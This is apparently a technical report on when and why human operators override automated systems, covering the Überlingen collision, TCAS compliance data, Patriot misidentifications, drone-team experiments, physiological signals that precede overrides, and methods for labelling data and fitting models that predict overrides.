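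Trust in automated driving in general also fell. Before the drives, 74 percent of participants agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, and afterwards 28 percent did. They had just experienced four failures in a single session, and the experiment had no group that drove without failures. The fall therefore shows how people react to a car that fails repeatedly, a much harsher test than occasional errors during ordinary use.

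The paper reports the ratings but no data on collisions, reaction times or numbers of takeovers, which the researchers plan to analyse later, so it does not show how trust affects safety, despite its title. Taking over may also not always have been the safer choice. If the driver did nothing, the car tried to keep its new, shorter distance, and a driver who took control could still crash. The useful result so far for drone teams is that a silent failure lowers people's opinion of a system more than a failure with a warning does.

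### When an override helped the whole team

Overrides helped most when the operator could do something the planner could not, such as sending a vehicle to a distant area that the planner's short search paths would have missed. They made no measurable difference when the software was already good at the task or when it followed fixed rules. This suggests that operators should focus on choosing where to search and which tasks to prioritize, and let the software assign vehicles to tasks unless they have information that it lacks.

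Any assessment of an override also has to allow for its effect on the other vehicles. If a change makes one of four equally important drones 10 percent more effective, the team gains 2.5 percent. But if making the change distracts the operator and each of the other three drones becomes 4 percent less effective, the team loses 3 percent, for a net loss of 0.5 percent. A net loss is more likely when the operator is already busy, replans often or takes direct control, and when the vehicles are still carrying out the last command.

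Mistakes had less serious consequences in these experiments than they would in combat. In the 2010 experiment, the vehicles could not be destroyed, so a bad change of plan wasted time but never lost an aircraft. Participants also sat at a desk for 10 or 15 minutes at a time, with no aircraft of their own to fly. A pilot would have less attention to spare for improving a search plan, but would risk much more by leaving a drone on a route towards an air-defence battery. The experiments are therefore a better guide to which plans an operator can improve than to how often a fighter pilot should intervene.

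## What operations and field trials show

Operators in the simulators risked little more than a poor score. In service, an override can save or kill people within a minute, and investigators have reconstructed a few such cases second by second. The best records come from civil aviation, where pilots sit in the aircraft that the system is designed to protect. Drone pilots face less danger from an override, but they usually know less about the vehicle's surroundings.

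### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both aircraft carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tracks nearby aircraft. When it predicts a collision, it issues a spoken instruction to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS did not fly either aircraft, so each crew had to carry out the advisory and could override it by choosing to ignore it or fly the other way.

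The two aircraft were at 36,000 feet on paths crossing at right angles, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The Tupolev's crew had been discussing the other aircraft on their TCAS display for more than 90 seconds, and their commander had also seen the aircraft itself. The sequence below comes from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official inquiry by Germany's air accident investigators.

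| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic nearby |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's pilot starts to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb" |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
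| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster; the copilot points this out too |

The Tupolev's pilot pushed the control column forward in the same second that TCAS advised a climb. The crew therefore began the descent in obedience to the controller, and overrode TCAS only by continuing it. Six seconds after the advisory, the pilot pulled back on the column, perhaps in doubt, and the descent stopped getting steeper. The controller then repeated the order to descend, and the pilot pushed forward again.

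The effect of this override is easier to estimate than most, because the Boeing's crew were following their own advisory and the recorders logged their descent. If the Boeing had kept to the 1,500 feet per minute that TCAS first required, it would have descended roughly 700 feet by the time the paths crossed. The aircraft would then have missed each other by about 700 feet if the Tupolev had stayed level, and about 1,400 feet if it had climbed as TCAS advised. These figures are rough and assume that neither aircraft would have turned differently, but the margins are large enough to show that the Tupolev's crew would have been much safer following TCAS, or even staying level.

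By the same calculation, the Boeing would have passed about 400 feet above the descending Tupolev if it had not sped up its descent as TCAS advised. Each crew was now carrying out its part of a different plan. The BFU concludes that once the Tupolev descended against its advisory, the outcome was left to chance.

### Why the crew followed the controller

The crew do not seem to have thought that TCAS was broken. In the exchanges BFU quotes, nobody questions whether it is working. The controller's order came first, and BFU thinks it ended the crew's uncertainty about what to do. When the copilot said that TCAS was calling for a climb, the pilot in command answered "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot sat behind the commander and had no duties on that flight. The two pilots at the controls never discussed the contradiction.

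BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. No recorder can confirm what they would have done, but the assumption fits the sequence of events. It also shows a limit of the account that compares an operator's trust in the automation with confidence in doing the job alone, because the Tupolev's crew relied on a third party, the controller.

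The crew had some support for this in their manuals. One passage in the Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. Another described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and suggested that TCAS would help when the crew had no contact with a controller. A third left the final decision to the pilot in command. The training guide called TCAS a "back-up", which could mean either a last resort that overrides everything else or a spare for when the main system fails. The operator's simulators had no TCAS, so the crew had never practised handling a conflict between TCAS and a controller.

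The controller knew less than the crew had reason to think. He could not see the TCAS advisories, and maintenance had removed a visual warning from his screen that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He was covering two workstations while his only colleague rested, and had spent time trying to call on a telephone system that was not working. He ordered the descent at least a minute too late to keep the aircraft properly separated. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was on their left.

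The BFU names the controller's late order and the descent against the TCAS advisory as the two immediate causes. It also blames the air navigation company for tolerating one-person night shifts, and the aviation authorities for incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS. It concludes that the Boeing's crew reacted correctly.

A headquarters that orders a pilot to redirect a drone could repeat the controller's mistake. Suppose two drones are about to collide, and their software coordinates a plan for one to turn left and the other right. Headquarters sees only the first drone and tells the pilot to turn it the other way. The second drone still follows the plan, and they collide. This collision is avoidable only if the pilot's display shows what both drones are about to do, or if the second drone's software replans as soon as the first leaves its planned path.

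The rule for airline pilots is clearer now. *Resolution advisories* (2025), a page from the Swiss regulator FOCA, says that pilots must obey advisories immediately, even if they contradict air traffic control. *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025), from the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, gives one exception, for cases where obeying would endanger the aircraft.

### How often pilots follow advisories

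Pilots still often fail to follow advisories correctly. The most detailed recent figures come from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. It found 1,256 initial advisories in more than nine million flight hours, about one every 7,000 hours, and assessed the 1,176 that lasted at least eight seconds.

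Eight seconds after the advisory, only 37.9 percent of pilots had followed it by a strict measure, and 55.0 percent by a more lenient one. The strict measure compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed that the advisory calls for. The lenient measure allows the pilot five seconds to react and then assumes a normal rate of acceleration. For example, if an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when TCAS advises a climb, the strict measure requires it to be climbing at about 1,200 feet per minute eight seconds later. The lenient measure requires only about 150, because a pilot who reacted on time could not have been climbing much faster by then.

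The choice of measure matters even more for pilots who seem to have flown the wrong way. IFATCA, the controllers' international federation, publicised the finding that 34 percent of pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Under the lenient measure, the figure is about 1 percent. Most of the difference comes from aircraft that were climbing or descending fast when TCAS advised them to level off. The strict measure counted them as opposing the advice because they were still climbing or descending after eight seconds, although many levelled off a little later. Michalski and Drozdowski themselves suspect that the strict measure counts too many opposite responses.

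Adding up their counts by type of advisory, under the lenient measure, gives a more useful picture.

| Response after eight seconds | Climb or descend (270 advisories) | Level off (759 advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 31% | 63% |
| Right direction, but too weak or slow | 39% | 28% |
| No response | 23% | 4% |
| Opposite direction | 3% | Under 1% |
| More than required | 3% | 5% |

A pilot who responds weakly to an advisory is flying poorly but has not rejected the advice. Only pilots who did nothing or went the opposite way could have been overriding TCAS. They account for 27 percent of cases for climb and descend advisories and 4 percent for level-offs. These figures are upper limits on overrides, since some of these pilots may have reacted late or missed the advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the pilots' reasons.

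The gap between 27 and 4 percent is what one would expect if pilots compare the advice with what they already planned to do. TCAS typically advises a level-off when two aircraft are approaching each other's height quickly but their clearances already require them to stop 1,000 feet apart, so the pilot only has to level off earlier than planned. An advisory to climb or descend may take the aircraft away from the height that the controller assigned. The comparison is weakened, though, because some pilots who "followed" a level-off may simply have been carrying out their own plan.

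Airline crews followed 59 percent of advisories and failed to respond to 6 percent, compared with 41 and 30 percent in a mixed group of military and other operations. The mixed group had only 46 advisories, and a larger share of them were to climb or descend, which pilots follow less often. The gap in non-response remains when only those two kinds are counted, with no response to 13 of 24 advisories in the mixed group and 28 of 186 among airlines. Military pilots may more often have had the other aircraft in sight or been flying near it on purpose, in which case some of these overrides were harmless.

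Ignoring an advisory seemed to bring aircraft closer together. In the closest encounters, the vertical distance after a climb advisory averaged 625 feet when the pilot followed it and 297 feet when there was no response, but the first average comes from only two encounters and the second from 17. In one encounter with no response, the vertical distance was 24 feet. The pattern was similar for descend advisories, also with few cases. Following level-off advisories had no clear benefit, partly because the aircraft often passed each other long after the advisory had ended.

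Lack of training does not explain much of this. In SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, of the pilots involved in an event where the crew did not follow an advisory, only about 5 percent said they had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. The content of the training may matter more. Only about 30 percent of training featured advisories that take an aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude, which are probably the hardest to accept.

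SKYbrary's 2025 page still refers readers to the 2022 assessment. Newer figures may come from airlines' flight recorders, which are more precise than radar. IATA, the airlines' association, planned to add the lenient measure to its shared data dashboard in 2025.

TCAS has a mode in which it warns of traffic but gives no instructions. Over 14 days, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 airline flights in this mode for at least five minutes at higher altitudes, 0.6 percent of the total. They believe most of these crews selected it by mistake. The traffic display still looks normal, so a pilot can easily miss the error. A drone operator with a similar switch could expect the software to propose an escape when it will only warn of the danger.

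### Automation that acts when the pilot does not

One remedy is to let the autopilot fly the advisory, which Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents as an answer to low compliance. TCAS then works under control by exception: the aircraft carries out the manoeuvre unless the pilot intervenes, so it responds even if the pilot freezes. This should reduce slow and weak responses, and it makes an override a deliberate choice that investigators can recognise in the data. A pilot can still override the autopilot, so it would not have stopped a determined crew from following the controller at Überlingen.

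The F-16 fighter has an automatic system for avoiding the ground. If the system predicts a crash and the pilot has not pulled up, it rolls the wings level, climbs and then returns control. It does not wait for consent because the pilot may be unconscious or disoriented, but a conscious pilot can override it.

Acting without the pilot also lets such a system wait longer, which should reduce needless interventions. Suppose a fighter is diving at 150 metres per second and needs 300 metres to pull out. A warning that gives the pilot five seconds to react has to sound at 1,050 metres, whereas an automatic pull-up can start just above 300. A pilot who intended to pull out at 600 metres would get a false alarm from the warning system but no intervention from the automatic one. Pilots who regularly fly low would soon lose patience with the false alarms. However, waiting longer leaves little room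 for error in the terrain map or the aircraft's position.

The same approach suits a drone only if one action is obviously safe. Pulling up is nearly always right when the ground is close. If a drone proposes to attack and the operator does not answer, the software has no comparable basis for treating the attack as the safer choice.

### Too little time to check a target

American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing all three airmen. Patriot tracks and classifies targets automatically. It wrongly classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired. This was a missed override, because the crew could have rejected the classification and did not.

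How much a crew can check depends on how far away the object is. For example, an object 20 kilometres away, closing at 250 metres per second, arrives in 80 seconds. If the battery has to fire with at least 30 seconds left, its crew have 50 seconds to decide. In that time they could compare the object's speed and height with those of a missile and check whether it is on a route that friendly aircraft use. They could also call headquarters, but an answer that took a minute would come too late. Holding fire to wait for it would be reasonable if the object were probably friendly, but disastrous if it were a missile.

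Because missile attacks are rare, most alarms may be false. If 10,000 friendly flights pass a battery, the software mistakes one in a thousand for a missile, and the enemy fires two missiles, 10 of the 12 apparent missiles are friendly aircraft.

In Ukraine, analysts face a large number of targets as well as limited time for each. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes Avengers, an AI platform that analyses drone and camera video and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. It does not fire weapons, and people still validate the targets. The author argues that the volume may make this validation nominal, with exhausted analysts approving recommendations that they cannot properly examine.

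That depends on the number of analysts, which the article doesn't give. Twelve thousand targets a week is about 71 an hour. If a proper check takes five minutes, six analysts on duty around the clock could keep up if the targets arrived evenly, but they probably don't. During an attack the system might flag several hundred in an hour, and the six analysts could check only 72 of them. The remaining targets would have to wait or get a much quicker check.

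The article gives no figures on how often analysts reject a target or how often they are wrong, so it gives reason to worry about rubber-stamping but does not show that it has happened in Ukraine. A rejection rate alone would not show whether it has, because analysts who reject almost nothing may have stopped checking, or the system may be nearly always right. Commanders could find out by having a second team review a random sample of approved targets with no time limit.

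Unlike Avengers, Octopus is an interceptor drone designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The argument for this is that during a mass attack, waiting for approvals could lead to more deaths than it prevents. That is persuasive where nearly everything in the area is an enemy drone, but much less so where friendly aircraft are also flying, as they were around the Patriots. With such interceptors, people make their main decision earlier, when they set where and when the drones may operate. The American directive on autonomous weapons likewise allows supervised systems to select and engage targets in defence against saturation attacks.

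### Armed robots at Fort Carson

The US Army's trials of robotic combat vehicles come closer to a complete manned-unmanned team. In 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson in Colorado commanded armed robotic vehicles from a modified armoured vehicle in live-fire exercises. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on 12 of these soldiers, eight of whom operated the robots or their guns while four ran the crewed vehicles. They trained in simulation and then on the vehicles.

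Four robot crews each completed seven engagements scored out of 100. They reached the Army's qualifying mark of 70 in 23 of the 28 engagements. Four of the five failures came from the least experienced crew, who were slow to identify targets and to fire.

The crews scored well but did not trust the robots. On a scale from 1 to 7, the vehicle operators rated the robots' trustworthiness at 1.57 and their autonomous capability at 1.43. The gunners' ratings were 3.50 and 2.00. Brewer and colleagues found that soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after substantial training. In discussions after the exercises, soldiers brought up safety, reliability and a lack of clear information when something went wrong.

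The crews may have had good reason to drive by hand. The vehicles had technical faults, and their speed in autonomous mode was limited for safety reasons, which could matter to a crew under time pressure even if the software never made a mistake. The researchers report no count of overrides, and a soldier who never switches on the autonomy isn't overriding it. The high scores therefore reflect the crews and their weapons more than the self-driving software.

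The gunners rated autonomous capability low even though they did not use the self-driving software to control the vehicle. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners may have picked up the opinion from the operators beside them, but the robot crews had only eight people, too few to confirm this. If the explanation is right, one pilot's bad experience with a drone could lead a whole squadron to override the drone more often.

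The Air Force faces a similar problem with its drone wingmen. *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) describes a paper by Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies. She argued that the service should involve pilots early in development, or they might not fully trust the drones in combat. The soldiers at Fort Carson were involved early, but the prototype was slow and unreliable. Early contact can teach pilots what a drone does badly, but they also need to see it again after engineers have fixed it.

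Test flights could provide better evidence if crews recorded a reason for every intervention. On the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software can fly, safety pilots sit in the cockpit and can switch the software off. A total of these disengagements would mix planned handovers with rescues, as Waymo's did for its cars. Recording the two separately, along with what the pilot expected the aircraft to do next, would show how often pilots correctly anticipated a mistake.

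## Signals that may precede an override

Software that predicts overrides can only use information available before the operator acts. This information comes from the vehicle, the mission, and sensors that track the operator's eyes, heart, skin or hands. The earlier a useful signal appears, the longer the lead time, which is the time between a prediction and the override.

Suppose the drone in the valley turns off its route. The helicopter operator notices after six seconds, starts reaching for the screen after nine and orders the drone back after ten. A system could predict the override ten seconds ahead from the turn, four seconds ahead from the operator's glance at the drone's track, perhaps two seconds ahead from a rise in sweating, and only one second ahead from the hand movement. But the turn is the least specific of these signals, because operators allow many turns without overriding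 them.

### The vehicle and the mission

The most useful vehicle signal is probably deviation from the plan, since operators tend to suspect a drone that does something they would not have done. A predictor can use how far the drone is from its route, how sharply it is turning and how long it has been off course. Speed matters because it limits how long the operator can wait before stepping in.

Faults and the software's confidence affect the operator mainly through the display. If a compass fails without a warning, the operator can react only to the bad course that follows. A useful record therefore includes what the display showed at each moment as well as the vehicle's actual condition.

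Mission signals are harder to interpret because the same signal can make an override more or less likely. A pilot may watch a drone more closely near an air-defence battery, or may be too busy avoiding a missile to watch it at all. An operator who has doubts 30 seconds before a strike has to act soon, but may not have time to confirm them. A poor link may make an operator worry about the drone and also discourage them from flying it by hand. Operators generally override less when they have other tasks. A predictor therefore has to combine these signals. A large deviation probably leads to an override if the operator is idle, but may go unnoticed during a radio call.

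The system already logs most vehicle and mission signals, so collecting them doesn't require anyone to wear a sensor. Software on the drone may also have this information before the operator does. If the link delays the picture by two seconds, the drone has data about a turn two seconds before the operator can see it.

### What sensors can measure in the operator

*Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions* (Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues, 2020), a US Army Research Laboratory review, argues for monitoring operators because mission events change their stress, workload, fatigue, vigilance and trust, which in turn affect their bodies and decisions. Software could then estimate these states from physiological measurements and use them to predict decisions. The review covers brain activity, heartbeat, skin conductance, eye tracking and facial expressions.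 The table adds control inputs and a second way of measuring brain activity. The delays in the table are typical rather than exact.

| Signal | What it measures | How fast it changes | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Where the eyes point and for how long | Several times a second | Anything new on the display, other tasks |
| Pupil size | Diameter of the pupil | Within about a second | Light, which usually has a larger effect than mental effort |
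| Heart rate | Time between heartbeats | Within a few seconds; variability takes 30 seconds or more to measure | Movement, breathing, talking, caffeine |
| Skin conductance | Sweating, from how well the skin carries a tiny current | Starts to rise after one to three seconds, then fades slowly | Heat, movement, a deep breath |
| Electrical brain activity | Voltages on the scalp | Within a fraction of a second | Blinks, jaw and head movements |
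| Blood oxygen in the brain | Light absorbed by blood behind the forehead | Peaks after five seconds or more | Heartbeat, blood flow in the scalp, a loose sensor |
| Facial expression | Muscle movements on video | Within about a second | Talking, poor light, an oxygen mask |
| Control inputs | Movements of the stick, pedals or screen controls | Almost immediately | Ordinary work, and the override itself |

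The slow signals are poor predictors of the exact moment of an override. In the valley example, blood oxygen might peak a second or more after the operator ordered the drone back. Slow signals may still show that an operator has been overloaded for several minutes and is likely to miss the next problem.

No single signal identifies a mental state. A pilot's heart may beat faster because of stress or because the aircraft is pulling out of a dive. If the pilot's skin conductance also rises while the aircraft is flying level, stress becomes a more likely explanation. Neubauer and colleagues therefore recommend combining signals and building known relationships between them into the model. They argue that this makes predictions easier to explain and reduces the need for data, which is hard to collect in military operations, although simpler models generally lose some accuracy.

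A model can predict overrides without first estimating the operator's trust or stress, a step that can add errors. Trust is an especially weak predictor of which operators override most, because its correlation with reliance is low.

### Drivers who could switch the automation off

The Army laboratory's convoy experiment is more relevant to overrides than most work on monitoring drivers, because participants decided when to use the automation. They sat on a moving platform and followed a simulated lead vehicle around a two-lane circuit. They had to stay in the lane, keep the right distance and avoid collisions while pressing buttons to classify pedestrians. Each participant did five drives of about 12 minutes, one manual and four with automation available. The automation controlled either speed alone or both speed and steering, and it worked well in some drives and badly in others.

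Drivers could switch the automation on or off during a drive, so switching it off was an override. Gremillion, Metcalfe and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of trust in autonomy for convoy operations*, looked for features of the simulated environment associated with these switches. They found that the course largely influenced when people used the automation. Use also tended to fall over time when the automation performed badly, and fell less, or sometimes rose, when it performed well. They interpret these trends as changes in trust, but another possible explanation is that drivers learned which parts of the course the automation handled badly.

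A predictor may therefore need a map of the route and a record of recent performance more than any sensor on the driver. A driver who has twice switched the automation off at the same bend may well do so again, even with a steady heart rate.

### Faces around a switch

In *Analysis of Facial Expressions*, Neubauer, Gremillion and colleagues (2020) examined video of the convoy drivers' faces. Of the 24 people recruited, they analysed the 19 with complete data. Software identified movements of individual facial muscles in each frame and combined them into scores for happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, anger and contempt. These scores overlap. For example, fear includes all four movements that make up surprise, such as raised eyebrows and a dropped jaw.

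The researchers sorted drivers into four groups by age, personality, response to uncertainty, and initial ratings of trust, stress and workload, then compared the groups' faces around each switch. They did not compare drivers who switched often with those who seldom did.

| Group | Drivers | Main traits, relative to the others | Facial expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Oldest, outgoing, open to change | Strongest overall, especially happiness and contempt |
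| 2 | 6 | Most anxious about uncertainty | Changed most around driving errors |
| 3 | 3 | Agreeable, low conscientiousness | Changed little around errors or switches |
| 4 | 4 | Youngest, most neurotic, preferred predictability | Changed most around switches in either direction |

Drivers' average facial expressions did not differ significantly between the driving conditions, so they were not a reliable sign of whether the automation was working well. The differences between groups are also uncertain. The group that reacted most to switches had only four people, so one unusually expressive driver could have produced much of the result.

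A further problem for prediction is that the researchers used ten-second windows centred on each switch, so half of each window came after the driver had acted. They describe the changes as reactions to switching, and a grimace after an override cannot help predict it. To find a warning sign, they would have to compare the five seconds before a switch with similar moments when the same driver left the automation alone.

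This work is probably most useful for setting each operator's baseline. A raised eyebrow may mean more in someone who rarely shows emotion than in someone whose face is always moving. Neubauer and colleagues likewise suggest using questionnaires to set the range of expression that software should expect from a person.

### When the car asks for help

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, July 2026) found that the hazard ahead affected drivers' takeovers much more than their earlier activity did. The study tested 38 licensed drivers, with an average age of 28, in a driving simulator. A spoken message asked the driver to take control in every drive, so none of these takeovers was an override.

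Each driver faced two hazards, a pedestrian who walked into the road and a crashed or stopped vehicle in the left lane. Before the message, the driver had no other task, held a conversation, or did a memory task that required recalling items heard two steps earlier. The table gives average results from the researchers' statistical models.

| | Pedestrian, no task | Pedestrian, conversation | Pedestrian, memory task | Crashed vehicle, no task |
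|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first control input to clearing the hazard | 15.1 s | 14.6 s | 15.1 s | 8.6 s |
| Average deceleration, m/s² | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Separate braking actions | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Changing the hazard shortened the manoeuvre by more than six seconds, while changing the task had almost no effect on its length. Conversation affected how much drivers varied their speed and braking, mainly in the drives with the crashed vehicle.

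Part of the difference between hazards may come from how the researchers measured them. A driver could clear a hazard by stopping, changing lanes or driving past it, and changing lanes can take much less time than stopping. The pedestrian also consistently came earlier, so drivers had more practice by the time they met the crashed vehicle. Azimi and colleagues acknowledge this and also note that the hazards differed in urgency and predictability as well as movement.

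Azimi and colleagues measured skin conductance, heart rate variability and blood oxygen in the front of the brain, and analysed how the hazard and the driver's other task affected these measures. They did not report a model that used the measures to predict how a driver took over, so the study does not show that the hazard predicted takeovers better than physiology did. The title's claim rests on a comparison of the hazard with the other task. Every drive included a takeover request, so the experiment also cannot show which bodily signals distinguish a driver who takes over from one who does not.

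Surprisingly, drivers had fewer skin conductance responses during the conversation and memory tasks than when they had no extra task. They also rated the memory task as less mentally demanding than having no extra task. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching the automation was itself demanding, or that drivers neglected the extra task to watch the road.

The skin results may simply reflect how long the recordings lasted. Drivers with no task had about 4.9 responses per recording, compared with 2.0 during the memory task, but the number per minute did not differ significantly. Dividing the average counts by the average rates suggests that the recordings lasted about 90 seconds without a task and 45 seconds with the memory task. This difference would not explain the workload ratings, but because counts depend on recording length, a predictor should use rates or windows of equal length.

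The heart data may also contain errors. The researchers measured heart rate variability from changes between successive beats, using a wristband. In the pedestrian drives without a task, it averaged 195 milliseconds, well above the 20 to 80 that is common in healthy adults at rest. A few missed beats could account for this. If a heart beats exactly once a second and the sensor misses one beat in a minute, one interval appears to last two seconds. The measured variability is then

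√[(1000² + 1000²) / 58] ≈ 186 milliseconds

although the true value is zero. The researchers' check removed a recording only when successive intervals differed by more than 2.5 seconds, so it would not have caught this error. A predictor using such data might mistake a loose wristband for a change in the operator's state.

### Trust ratings as a substitute for overrides

Some studies closer to military teaming relate bodily signals to trust, but do not test whether the signals come before an override. Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, analysed data from seven soldiers in an Army simulator. The soldiers operated a crewed vehicle and two robotic combat vehicles in missions such as attacks and hasty defences, and rated their trust after each mission.

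The researchers examined about 300 measures. Those that correlated with trust in the automated systems included heart rate, breathing rate, some brain signals, variation in pupil size and how descriptively soldiers spoke. Testing 300 measures against a single trust score at the usual 5 percent threshold could produce about 15 significant correlations by chance alone. The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and the results are best treated as signals to test again.

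Post-mission ratings also provide little information about when something happened. Each mission lasted roughly 20 minutes, so one rating covered about forty of the 30-second windows that Crowell and colleagues used for heart rate. If a soldier lost trust after one bad manoeuvre, researchers could not tell from the rating in which window this happened.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, collected trust ratings more often. Ten participants watched moving targets on a map and each answered "yes" or "no" to 120 alerts from a simulated agent, rating their trust after every six. The researchers used a model to fill in trust between ratings, then tried to estimate from eye movements whether people trusted the agent too much or too little. The length of fixations (pauses of the eyes) and of the jumps between them contributed most to the estimates.

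The 120 answers would have been a more direct target than trust for predicting overrides. Rejecting an alert is similar to vetoing a drone's proposal, and the computer recorded every answer. Wang and colleagues had good reasons to study trust, but a team that wants to predict vetoes can use recorded vetoes as the target, without having to estimate trust between questionnaires.

### Turning a recording into examples

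To train a predictor, an analyst cuts each recording into short windows and marks which ones an override followed. Suppose the software makes a prediction every second, using the previous ten seconds of signals. It has to give at least g seconds' warning, and it looks for overrides in the H seconds after that. If an override starts at time T, the analyst marks the window ending at time t as positive when

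t + g < T ≤ t + g + H

If g is two seconds, H is five seconds and an override occurs at 100 seconds, the windows ending at 93, 94, 95, 96 and 97 seconds are positive. Those ending at 98 and 99 seconds are too late to be useful, and the analyst should leave them out of training. Marking them as negative would train the model to treat the signs just before an override as evidence that no override is coming.

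The analyst should also leave out the time when the operator is already in control, since there is nothing to override. If a driver makes six overrides in a 12-minute drive and drives by hand for 30 seconds after each, 528 of the 720 windows remain, and 30 of them are positive. The base rate, meaning the share of windows followed by an override, is then about 6 percent. Doubling H to ten seconds would roughly double it to 11 percent with no change in the driver's behaviour. Two studies can therefore report different base rates only because they use different values of H.

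Vetoes need a different unit of analysis, with each proposal the drone submits for consent treated as one example. The signals for that example must come from before the operator answers. Requested takeovers and planned handovers need their own label, because if they are marked as overrides, the model may learn to recognise the request message. An override that arrives too late to change the drone's path still belongs in the data, because the operator did decide to act.

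The label should give the time the operator started to act, which may be well before the vehicle responded. Azimi and colleagues marked the start of manual control when a driver pressed the brake or accelerator by more than 1 percent or turned the wheel by more than one degree. These limits prevent small sensor errors from counting as actions, but the driver's foot starts moving before the pedal does, so the recorded start is late. The study also recorded vehicle data only once a second, which could add up to a second to the delay.

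### Aligning the clocks

The vehicle, eye tracker and wristband often have separate clocks, and a small error between them can reverse the apparent order of a signal and an override. If a wristband's timestamps are two seconds too early, a jump in heart rate one second after a takeover will seem to come one second before it. A model that uses this data will then appear to predict the takeover from the driver's reaction to it.

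Azimi and colleagues aligned their recordings using computer timestamps and markers for events such as the takeover request. A stronger check is to create an event at the start and end of each session that every device can detect, such as a tap on the wristband in view of the camera. If the offset between two devices changes from the first tap to the second, one clock is running faster than the other, and the analyst can correct for it.

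Link delay needs a similar correction, so the override time has to come from the operator's control station. If an operator sends an order at 100 seconds and the drone receives it at 102, the drone's log records the override two seconds late. A window ending one second before the logged override would then include one second of data from after the operator acted.

Sensor data can also be missing or unusable. In the driving study, an incorrect procedure made nine participants' brain recordings unusable, and the wristband recorded nothing for four participants during the relevant period. A predictor trained only on complete recordings may do badly when a sensor slips in a real vehicle. It is better to include incomplete recordings, mark the missing signals, and check whether the operator caused the gap by reaching for the controls.

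### Excluding the act itself

Leakage occurs when training data contain information that would not be available when the prediction is made. The centred windows in the convoy study would cause it if used to train a predictor. Common ways of cleaning data can also cause it, though less obviously. Azimi and colleagues smoothed speed over five samples, calculated acceleration from the samples on either side, and smoothed the result over another five. At one sample per second, with centred filters, each acceleration value could depend on speeds recorded up to five seconds later. This does no harm when analysing completed takeovers, but it would give a predictor information about braking that had not yet happened.

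Some methods of filling gaps in the data also use values that would not yet be available during a mission. Wang and colleagues replaced missing eye data with the last recorded value, which software could do in real time. Interpolating between the values on either side of a gap uses a value recorded after the gap. Subtracting an operator's average heart rate for the whole mission also uses later data, but subtracting a resting average recorded before the mission does not.

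A camera could detect a hand moving towards the control in time to predict an override, but the operator has usually decided by then, and the lead time may be less than a second. If such movements remain in the data, a model can score well by detecting overrides that have already begun. To avoid this, analysts can find the start of the movement on video and use only the signals recorded before it.

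Glances at the override button are hard to classify because an operator may look at it while still deciding, or only to guide a hand that is about to move. Removing them all could discard the best early sign of doubt, but keeping them all could make the predictor seem more useful than it is. A reasonable test is to train separate versions of the model on signals that end one, two and four seconds before the hand moves. If the model works only when the last second is included, it is probably detecting the reach rather than the operator's doubt.

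The analyst also has to keep related windows together when setting aside data to test the model. Two ten-second windows that start one second apart share nine seconds of signals, so if one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the model is tested largely on signals it was trained on. Setting aside whole drives prevents this. Setting aside all the data from some operators also shows whether the signals mean the same thing in people who are absent from the training data.

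## Models that predict overrides

The most direct way to predict an override is to calculate its probability from the signals in each short window of time. Other models first estimate how much the operator trusts the system, then use that estimate to predict what the operator will do. The trust estimate can help explain a prediction, but it can also add errors.

### A probability for each window

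Let h be the probability that the operator overrides the drone in the next window, given that they have not done so yet. Logistic regression calculates h from the signals x₁, x₂ and so on:

h = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The fitting software finds the weights b that make the recorded pattern of overrides most likely. A signal raises h if its weight is positive and lowers it if negative.

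Suppose the drone in the valley has turned off its route, each window lasts one second, and the only signal is the drone's distance from the route in metres. With made-up weights, z = −6 + 0.01 × distance. While the drone is on its route, h is about 0.25 percent. At 210 metres from the route, h reaches 2 percent, and at 380 metres it reaches 10 percent.

If h stays the same, the probability of an override within n windows is

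1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

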